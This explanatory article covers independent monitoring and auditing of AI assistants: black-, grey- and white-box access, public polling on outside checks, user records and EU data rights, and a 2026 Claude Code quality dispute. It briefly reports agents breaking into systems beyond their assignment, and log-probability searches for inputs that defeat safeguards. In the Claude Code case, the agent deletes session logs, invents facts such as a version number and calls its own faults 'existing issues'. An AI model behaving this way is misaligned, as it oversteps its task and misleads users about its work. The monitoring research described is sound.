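# Independent monitoring of AI assistants by users and third parties

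## What does it mean to monitor an AI assistant independently?

An AI assistant is a product, built on a language model, that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The provider is the company that runs the assistant or sells access to its underlying model. Providers test their own assistants and publish some of what they find. Independent monitoring means that someone other than the provider tries to find out what an assistant does. The monitor may be a user who keeps her own conversations, a group of volunteers who pool theirs, a university laboratory, an auditing firm or a public authority.

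Monitoring is the broadest of several terms that writers in the field use loosely. It includes both a formal audit and a user rereading last week's chats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that operates it. The paper uses "audit" to mean a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which may involve both. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds auditability, which is whether the data, documents and logs needed for an audit exist and are open enough to outsiders.

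### One request, from keyboard to reply

Suppose a voter asks an assistant on her phone what the Senate candidates in her state propose on health care. The app sends her question to the provider's servers. Before the model receives it, software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a longer text that contains the question and much else. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) expresses this as agent = model + harness, where an agent is a system that can act through tools and the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model.

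The system prompt, near the top of that longer text, is a set of instructions that the provider or a developer wrote before the conversation began. According to *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing such prompts, developers rely on the system prompt more than on anything else to turn a general model into a particular product, and they rarely disclose it to users. A model may receive several layers of instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a ranking in which the model developer's instructions come first, the deploying company's second and the user's last, so the upper layers can override a user who cannot read them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that some providers advise developers to have the model "respectfully decline" when a user asks to see the prompt.

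Where companies disclose their system prompts, the disclosure is partial. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version used in some chats with web search turned off. The voter's question would probably trigger a search, so the published prompt may not be the one that shaped her answer. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never using system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. An outsider who cannot read those messages cannot directly verify that.

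The harness may also add memory, meaning notes about the user from earlier conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) divides memory into four stages: which notes exist, which ones the harness retrieves for this question, how it words them, and where it places them in the text. For example, it can put them in a message just before the user's own that the interface never displays. Commercial products may offer memory settings, but they seldom let users fully see or control the underlying system.

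Then the harness passes everything to a model. The harness's settings determine which model it uses and how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and routing rules can send different parts of a task to different models. The model returns text. If the text contains a request for a web search, the harness runs the search, adds the results and calls the model again, repeating this loop until an answer is ready or a limit stops it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a research agent going through such a loop and identifies eight separable functions in the harness. These include permissions (in the paper's example, searching is automatic, but submitting a form needs the user's approval), a sandbox that limits which sites and files the agent can reach, and a check that the cited pages support the final claims. Finally, the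 reply appears on the phone, perhaps with links.

The table shows the usual situation for a consumer assistant, though products differ. Here, "admitted auditor" means an outsider to whom the company has given access under an agreement.

| Part of the request | User | Outside researcher | Admitted auditor | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and reply | Her own | Test messages, or chats that users donate | Tests; real chats only if the agreement covers them | Everything it stores |
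| System prompt | Published versions, if any | Published versions, if any | If the agreement covers it | Its own layer in full |
| Memory | Whatever the settings page displays | The same, in test accounts | If the agreement covers it | In full |
| Model and settings | The name on the screen | The name the service reports | Partly or fully, depending on access | In full |
| Tool calls | Whatever the interface displays | The same | Logs, if the agreement covers them | In full |
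| Model's weights and activations | No | No, unless the developer has released them | Only with white-box access | Yes, if it runs the model itself |

When one company builds its assistant on another's model, neither may hold the whole record, and an auditor may need access to both.

An assistant's behaviour depends a good deal on the parts outside the model, such as the harness and system prompt, so a test of a model in one harness is weak evidence about an assistant that runs the same model in another. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, although the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. They also cite a preliminary result from OpenAI suggesting that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could be more than 100 times lower with the production harness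 and system prompt than in the research set-up. That figure is the developer's own and comes from a single security evaluation.

### Observing, logging and testing

The voter might notice that her answer relies on a single newspaper. This kind of observation takes little effort, but one answer isn't enough to show a pattern. If she keeps a session log (a stored record of messages, tool calls, times and settings), she can count how often the newspaper appears over a month. She still couldn't tell from the count why it appears. The paper might cover the race best, or the assistant might have a note in memory that she likes it. To separate these explanations, somebody has to run a test by asking the same question many times with the note and many times without it, then comparing the answers. The repetition is necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

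Logs vary greatly in how much they hold. A user's exported chat history may contain little beyond the visible conversation. Hagar's research software records the system prompt, the full text sent to the model before each call, every tool definition and tool call, each memory from selection to insertion, and every file change. With such a record, a researcher can read what the model received instead of inferring it from the reply. Tests also have a weakness, because the tester invents the situation. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, makes this point about studies of online feeds, where records that real people donate reflect actual experience better than simulated users do.

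Monitors also have to choose when and how often to check. Anyone with an account can examine an assistant after its release, but before then an outsider can do so only if the company invites the examination or the law requires it. A one-off audit describes the system as it was on certain dates, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They propose matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, an extra review after a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of behaviour and configuration. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) treat continuous monitoring as a statistical problem, in which the monitor keeps using noisy and incomplete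 data to estimate the risk that a system has crossed a stated limit. This requires ongoing access, which is harder to obtain than access for three weeks.

### Levels of access

The standard names for degrees of access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define them in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate values. A common example is the log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token (a word or part of a word). Log probabilities can guide a search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, which are the values computed inside it while it processes a text. The auditor can also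 fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to look for dormant capabilities. The paper also describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.

Black-box access is the least an auditor can work with. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. But if the assistant refuses the voter's question, an outsider cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model, the system prompt or a filter on the output. There are also far too many possible questions to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of. Experiments are needed to determine how much better auditors do with more access.

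Another kind of access is to the company's documents and staff, which no number of queries can replace. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include source code, training data, deployment details and the company's internal test results. (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* instead counts source code and the training procedure as white-box access.) Brundage and colleagues add incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews. Deployment details matter for a hosted assistant because an auditor could have all the model's weights and still not know which system prompt, memory rules or routing the public receives. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect the auditor, at the second of their four levels of assurance, to confirm that the model and system under examination are the ones the company deploys.

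### Four questions about independence

A monitor can be outside the company and still depend on it. Monitors differ in who chooses what they examine, who pays them, who controls publication, and who can end their access, and a monitor may be independent in some of these respects but not others. In the table, the usual levels of access for users, researchers, auditors and regulators follow Vadlamani and colleagues. The other entries describe a typical case, which contracts and national law can change.

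| Monitor | Usual access | Who chooses what to examine | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Black-box, plus her own records | The user | The user | The user | The provider, by closing the account |
| Volunteer crowd | Black-box, plus donated records | The organisers | The organisers or a donor | The organisers, within the volunteers' consent | Each volunteer; the provider |
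| University group | Black-box | The researchers | The university or a grant | The researchers | The provider, by blocking accounts |
| Paid auditor | Grey-box | The parties to the contract | Usually the company | The contract sets the terms | The company, within the contract |
| Regulator | Grey-box or white-box | The regulator, within its powers | The public | The regulator, within secrecy rules | Lawmakers or a court |

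Monitors who are freest to choose their questions can generally see the least, while paid auditors can see more but have less freedom. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of the work. Payment adds to the developers' influence. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the lightest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so few outsiders can pay for one themselves. Barring fees that depend on the findings helps only in part, because an auditor who hopes for a second contract may still soften the first report. Auditors in other industries limit this dependence by capping each client's share of their annual fees, typically at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a low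 cap is practical with so few frontier companies to audit.

University groups and journalists work without a contract with the company, so they lack the legal protection it would give them. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the researcher Deb Raji describes companies that responded to outside auditors with civil suits or with criminal charges under anti-hacking laws. She proposes that a public board certify auditors and that regulators arrange their access to data, which would take the power to end an audit away from the company. Companies already have less power to end a regulator's audit, provided the regulator has the legal powers it needs and the technical staff to use them.

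A company that can see an evaluator's tests can influence the result, because it could correct the assistant's answers to those particular questions without fixing the underlying fault. For this reason, *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in external evaluation, argues that evaluators need confidentiality from the company as much as the company needs it from them. A user or university group that tests through an ordinary account doesn't have that confidentiality, because every test message passes through the company's servers.

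Internal audit teams have the deepest access, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard the teams' work as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### From paired testers to chatbots

The basic method of testing from outside is older than AI assistants. To detect discrimination in housing or hiring, social scientists train pairs of testers who match on every characteristic except one, such as race or sex, and send both to apply for the same flat or job. If landlords or employers treat the two groups differently over many applications, that characteristic is the likely cause. Critics objected that two people never match completely, and that an employer may react to a difference the researcher overlooked. Written applications under different names remove differences in appearance, but a name can suggest social class as well as race.

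Researchers later applied the design to online platforms. Instead of human testers, they used "sock puppets", artificial accounts that differ in one attribute, and compared what a search engine or website returned to each. In search audits, they also ran identical accounts side by side to learn how much the results varied anyway.

Other audits of algorithms worked from records, the best known being that of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues report that a later auditing tool supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. An auditor of an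 AI assistant faces the same problem and has to state the standard before drawing conclusions from the results.

Paired testing works better on software than on employers, since a researcher can repeat a query thousands of times. But many researchers test assistants through the programming interface (API) that providers sell to developers, and those results may not hold for the app. Anthropic, for example, states that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the API. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong a claim for assistants.

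Hagar's study applies the paired design to an agent's memory. Six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections in 3,000 trials. Hagar fixed the search results in advance and varied only the stored note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, with large differences between models. Hagar ran the trials in Pi, an open-source harness, and could read and alter every part of it. ChatGPT or Claude may store, word and place such notes differently, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

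## Why do people want someone other than the company to check?

Outside checks cost money and require companies to give up some control, so they are unlikely to last unless the public wants them and accepts whoever does the checking. In surveys, large majorities favour outside checks, but there is far less agreement about who should do them.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults carried out for RAND, an American policy research institute, in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation. On a ten-point scale, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or more.

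Sargent and colleagues then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. They read it as "no opinion", but someone who distrusted every option would have chosen it too. Among respondents who picked a form of governance, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The list did not include an independent auditor, and a person could reasonably want the developer to run its own model and somebody else to inspect it.

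### Four attitudes that polls run together

The voter who asked an assistant about Senate candidates might distrust its answer. She might also distrust the company, perhaps because she suspects it would hide a fault. She might want an outsider to check the assistant, and she might have a view on whether a particular outsider is fit to do it. These attitudes don't always go together. She could find the answers reliable and still want an audit, much as shareholders want one from a firm they believe to be honest. Polls often group all these attitudes as "trust in AI". Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), for example, measures trust mainly by whether people trust AI brands to do the right thing, which is a separate question from whether they find the answers accurate.

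Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults whether they agreed or disagreed that they trust AI tools to give them accurate information, and 45% agreed. The different answer options probably explain much of the gap, because a person who trusts AI some of the time can honestly "somewhat agree" with Verasight's statement.

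Distrust of companies is also widespread. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That question covered any business that uses AI, including banks and shops. The polling firm Verasight, in a survey it sponsored itself, asked about the rules AI companies have proposed for their industry. Of the respondents, 43% thought the companies had designed these proposals primarily to benefit themselves, 9% thought the main aim was to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% were unsure. People who doubt a company's motives have a reason to want outside checks even if its products work well.

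Support for the checks is even higher. In the Verasight survey, reported in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 89% supported requiring companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent, third-party evaluators before deployment, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological strength. Asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents wanted experts to test alongside the company or the government.

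How much people trust a checker depends heavily on who the question names. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a survey by a non-profit that works on AI governance, in which 71% trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), a December 2025 poll for an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, found that 36% trusted "the Trump Administration" a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 54% globally.

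Company ratings vary just as much. Fathom found that 61% trust technology companies, but The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. When Verasight asked people to choose between the government and Anthropic as judge of whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. The government and Anthropic were in a public dispute over a new model at the time, which may have affected the answers.

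None of these questions names an existing auditing organisation, so each respondent can picture a different "independent expert", and may not picture one paid by the company. The high figures for experts are therefore evidence that people want independent experts to check, but only weak evidence that they trust current auditors. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a survey of 1,000 US adults in August 2026, found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. Among people who use AI daily, 29% chose a coalition of AI companies, compared with 18% of all adults.

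### Using what one does not trust

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of US adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Among employed adults, 31% say their job requires them to use it.

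Low stakes explain part of the combination. A user can ask for a recipe or a draft letter without much confidence in the result, because she will see most of the mistakes and the rest will do little harm. The same person may refuse to let software decide whether she gets a loan. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. People may also worry about effects they don't see in their own use. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports concern about society even among people whose own experience of AI has been good.

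Many users who distrust AI assistants don't check the answers they receive. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults in May 2026, more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Frequent use doesn't seem to teach people much about the technology either. Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. The questions tested general knowledge rather than skill at catching errors, but the result gives little reason to expect experienced users to do an auditor's work.

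Most heavy users also see a need for outside control. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summer 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. Just Capital found that 78% of daily users would support pausing or slowing development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully, compared with 72% of all adults.

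### Change over time

In the Bentley-Gallup series, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above its level in 2023 and 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 shifted most in the latest year, with their trust in businesses falling from 30% to 20%.

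The Annenberg survey re-interviewed most of its panel, with 1,330 respondents in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Over the same period, opposition to new data centres in the respondents' own area rose by 12 points, so the survey could detect a large change of opinion.

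An average can also stay stable while groups move in opposite directions. In the Rutgers series, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Politics, perhaps the change of government, is a more likely cause than product quality, since assistants didn't become worse for one party and better for the other. The latest Rutgers wave had 5,154 respondents, but they came from a non-random online sample, so its levels deserve less weight than those from Annenberg's probability-based panel.

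### British surveys

British surveys have mostly asked about a regulator, which would have legal powers that a private auditor lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI* reports that over 75% in the same survey wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

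The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, published a further poll in December 2025. According to TechRound, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. People who hold both views want a regulator that is independent of ministers as well as companies. NatCen, a British social research institute, reports a lower figure, with 58% saying an independent regulator should have responsibility for AI. The figures don't conflict, because people can approve of a regulator without thinking it should have that responsibility.

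### What happens when the question names a cost

Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially on a subject they haven't thought about. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. Both beliefs can be true, but a headline quoting only one figure would mislead.

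Verasight's 89% comes from a question with four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and no way to say "not sure". On other questions in the same survey that offered a noncommittal answer, 33% to 56% of respondents chose it. In that survey, 64% to 69% also supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Such broad support for so drastic a measure suggests that respondents weren't weighing the consequences closely. Gallup's 72% for expert testing is probably the better guide, because respondents chose among possible testers.

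Fathom tried to find out how much of the support remains once people consider the trade-offs. Its pollster surveyed 2,036 Americans online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated 20 principles, rated them again with a trade-off attached, and then chose between competing positions. The table compares some of the results with those of the other polls. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

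| Proposal | Cost or alternative in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review before deployment (Verasight) | None | 89% support |
| Slowing AGI development until the risks are clearer (Fathom) | None | 83% support |
| Trust and verification (Fathom) | Slower innovation | 86% call it important |
| Rules for AI safety and data security (Vigers and Lall) | Slower development of AI | 80% prefer the rules, 9% prefer speed |
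| Sharing decisions about AI (Fathom) | Leaving them to companies | 53% to 35% |
| International coordination on AGI (Fathom) | The US keeps full control of its AI | 49% to 41% |

Support for verification hardly changes when it would mean slower innovation. This may be because "slower innovation" is vague and respondents wouldn't feel its effects. Losing national control is more concrete, and Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when the question said that the US would have to cede control.

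In Fathom's survey, 90% of respondents said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before children use them. But the public was split when asked to choose between this and a faster launch with continued monitoring, a choice close to one regulators face. Broad support for checking therefore doesn't show whether people think it should come before release or continue afterward.

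The trade-offs in published surveys burden companies, taxpayers or the country. They don't include a higher subscription price or an auditor reading the respondent's own chats, and support for audits could be lower if they did.

Sponsors influence which questions get asked. Fathom's press release for its survey, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, links the results to state bills on independent verification. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) includes the Ada Lovelace Institute's own case that AI should be "safe before sale". ITIF, a think tank generally wary of heavy regulation, chose a different emphasis in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). When a question mentioned unintended consequences, 56% of UK respondents wanted lawmakers to move cautiously before making new laws. Yet 70% in the same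 poll wanted to hold AI companies legally accountable for harm. Sponsors with opposing aims find majorities for some outside control, so slanted questions alone are unlikely to explain those majorities.

### Would an audit change anyone's mind?

Just Capital found that 55% of Americans say a slowdown to allow more careful evaluation would increase their trust in AI models. Like the British respondents who expected laws to make them more comfortable, these Americans were predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

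TechRound reports that Nesta, a British innovation charity, held workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Beforehand, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing social care process. After discussing and testing the tool, 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. These figures come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change of opinion. The workshops also combined explanation, discussion and hands-on use, with no comparison group that went without them.

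Researchers would have to show the same assistant to randomly chosen groups, some with an audit report and some without, to isolate the effect of the audit. They would also have to record how much each group relied on the assistant's answers and how much people said they trusted it. They could also vary who did the audit and who paid for it. Some of the reports should describe serious faults. If trust rose just as much among people who received those reports, the participants would be responding to the existence of an audit rather than its findings.

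## What can users learn from records of their own assistant?

A user who wants to check an assistant herself needs a record more reliable than her memory. How much she can record depends mainly on where the harness runs. When the voter asks about Senate candidates on her phone, the harness runs on the provider's servers, and she receives little besides the finished reply. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs its harness on the user's computer. The harness reads and edits files there and sends the model a new request after each step, so the user can save most of what the harness and the model send each other.

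### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it captures | What it misses | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account export | Messages and replies, usually with times | System prompt, hidden reasoning, most server-side settings | A few clicks, then some way to search a large file |
| Session files on the user's machine | Messages, tool calls and their results, file edits | Reasoning the provider hides, server-side settings, deleted sessions | Finding a folder; a short script to count things |
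| Logs of API calls | The full request, the settings sent with it and the response | Anything the provider adds or changes after the request arrives | Programming |
| Local proxy | Traffic between a program and the provider, including any system prompt the program sends | Everything that happens on the provider's servers | Networking and certificates |
| Browser extension | The chat as the page displays it | Anything the page doesn't display; chats on other devices | Almost none to install one, programming to write one |
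| Tool-call traces | Which tools an agent used, in what order, for how long | Why the model chose them | Some programming and statistics |

Most of these records lack the model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Ronacher (2026) notes that users of closed models usually can't see this text, but users of open-weight models can.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users download their chat history from the settings page. An export includes only what the account still stores, so deleted chats may be missing. A browser extension can save each chat as it happens, but it can also send those chats to someone else, a risk that a later section covers.

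According to the blog post *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI keep a transcript of every session in a folder on the user's computer, whereas ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor keep theirs in the cloud. Willison (2025) describes ccusage, a small program that uses the local transcripts to summarize usage and estimated daily cost. Users can also count events themselves, as *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* does for one project, finding 257 errors in 3,853 tool calls.

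Such files can be incomplete because Claude Code keeps old sessions only for a set number of days, which Willison sets to 99,999. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) also lists an April fix for a fault that made Claude Code drop transcript entries without warning, for example when the disk was full.

A developer who calls the API directly writes the request herself and can save it exactly. Claude Code has also had an option to log full requests and responses since version 2.1.111, released on 16 April 2026. For software without such an option, the user can route her traffic through a local proxy, a program that records it. Because the traffic is encrypted, she first has to make her computer trust the proxy's certificate. If the software assembles the system prompt on her computer, the proxy can capture that prompt, and she can check some of the company's statements against it. InfoQ's *Anthropic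 Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others could check that claim if they had a saved request with a date and version number.

Tool-call traces can leave out the text altogether. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that collects agent traces, asks contributors for the model, token counts, tool names and timing of each step. This data can show that an agent has started editing more and reading less, but not whether its edits are good.

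### What EU law adds

People in the European Union can also demand records. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person to a copy of the personal data a company processes about her. The company normally has one month to answer, with two more for complex requests, and the first copy is free. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. In another case that year, it held that a patient requesting his dental records didn't have to give a reason, so a user can rely on Article 15 even if her purpose is to check the assistant rather than to protect her privacy.

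Article 20, on portability, is narrower. It covers only data that the person "provided" to the company and that the company processes by automated means, based on her consent or a contract. The company must supply this data in a structured, machine-readable format. European data protection authorities read "provided" to include data observed from her use of a service, such as an activity log, but not conclusions the company has drawn about her.

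Articles 15 and 20 both cover the voter's own messages. Article 15 also covers replies and memory notes that contain information about her. Article 20 is a weaker basis for requesting those, because it is doubtful that she "provided" a reply the model wrote or a note in which the assistant inferred her politics. The system prompt is usually the same for every user, so it isn't personal data. Stored reasoning about her request could be, but the provider might object that disclosing it would reveal trade secrets, and a regulator or court would have to weigh that objection against her interest in access. If her employer supplies the assistant, she will usually have to ask the employer. She can use these rights to get the conversation, but not most of the settings that would help explain it.

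### The Claude Code complaint of 2026

In early April 2026 a user filed a fault report, issue 42796, in Claude Code's public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. StanAngeloff shared it on the forum Hacker News under its original title, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the user's account to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD.

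The logs behind the complaint belonged to another developer, Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the full analysis, which Claude wrote up. It covers 6,852 session files from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Most of Vanik's January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them.

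| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik had also written a "stop hook", a script that runs when the model is about to finish. It searched the model's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue" and, if it found one, made the model carry on. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and had never fired before then. Only 18 of these flags were for stopping too early, while 73 were for denying responsibility for a fault, for example by calling it an "existing issue", and 40 were for asking permission. The total is approximate, because the category counts add up to 149 and the daily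 counts to 176.

The complaint blamed reduced reasoning. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped storing the model's reasoning in session files. The hidden share passed half on 8 March, the day a separate report of declining quality appeared. Vanik estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks with visible reasoning, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by late February. Most of the decline came before any reasoning was hidden, so hiding it can't have caused the decline, though it did make the decline harder to see.

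Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, but that stored transcripts no longer contained the text, which was probably affecting the analysis. He also said that on 9 February, with the model Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn. On 3 March, he said, the default effort setting had dropped from high to medium, with a notice to users. He suggested setting it back to high. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo answered that her team had already been using the maximum setting for some time without any benefit.

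Cherny then looked at five transcripts from a different user. Anthropic's telemetry confirmed that every request had used high effort, but Cherny found no reasoning in the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number. Turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon reported similar failures with it off. The five transcripts were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show how common the fault was. They do show that the provider could learn much more than users could, because it had the length of the reasoning at each turn.

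On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

| Start | Change | Reported effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort lowered from high to medium to cut delays | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April: default raised again |
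| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug repeated this at every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits draining faster | 10 April, version 2.1.101 |
| 16 April | System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | A 3% drop in one evaluation | 20 April, version 2.1.116 |

Anthropic's own tests had missed or underestimated all three problems. Medium effort had scored only slightly lower in internal testing. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. The new system prompt had passed several weeks of tests, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set.

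### Why the logs could not settle the cause

The dates don't support InfoQ's conclusion that the symptoms in the complaint "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. In Vanik's weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The caching bug overlapped with only the last week of his logs, and the system prompt changed after they ended. If his sessions used maximum effort, the new default effort level wouldn't have affected them. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but Anthropic's April account doesn't list it as a cause, and the timing doesn't prove that it was one because Vanik's work was changing too.

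In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a codebase. By early March he was running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The agent may need to read less when building a project from scratch than when working on an old one, so the ratio could have fallen even if Claude had not changed. The percentages also imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March, so a few unusual tasks could have raised the starting figure.

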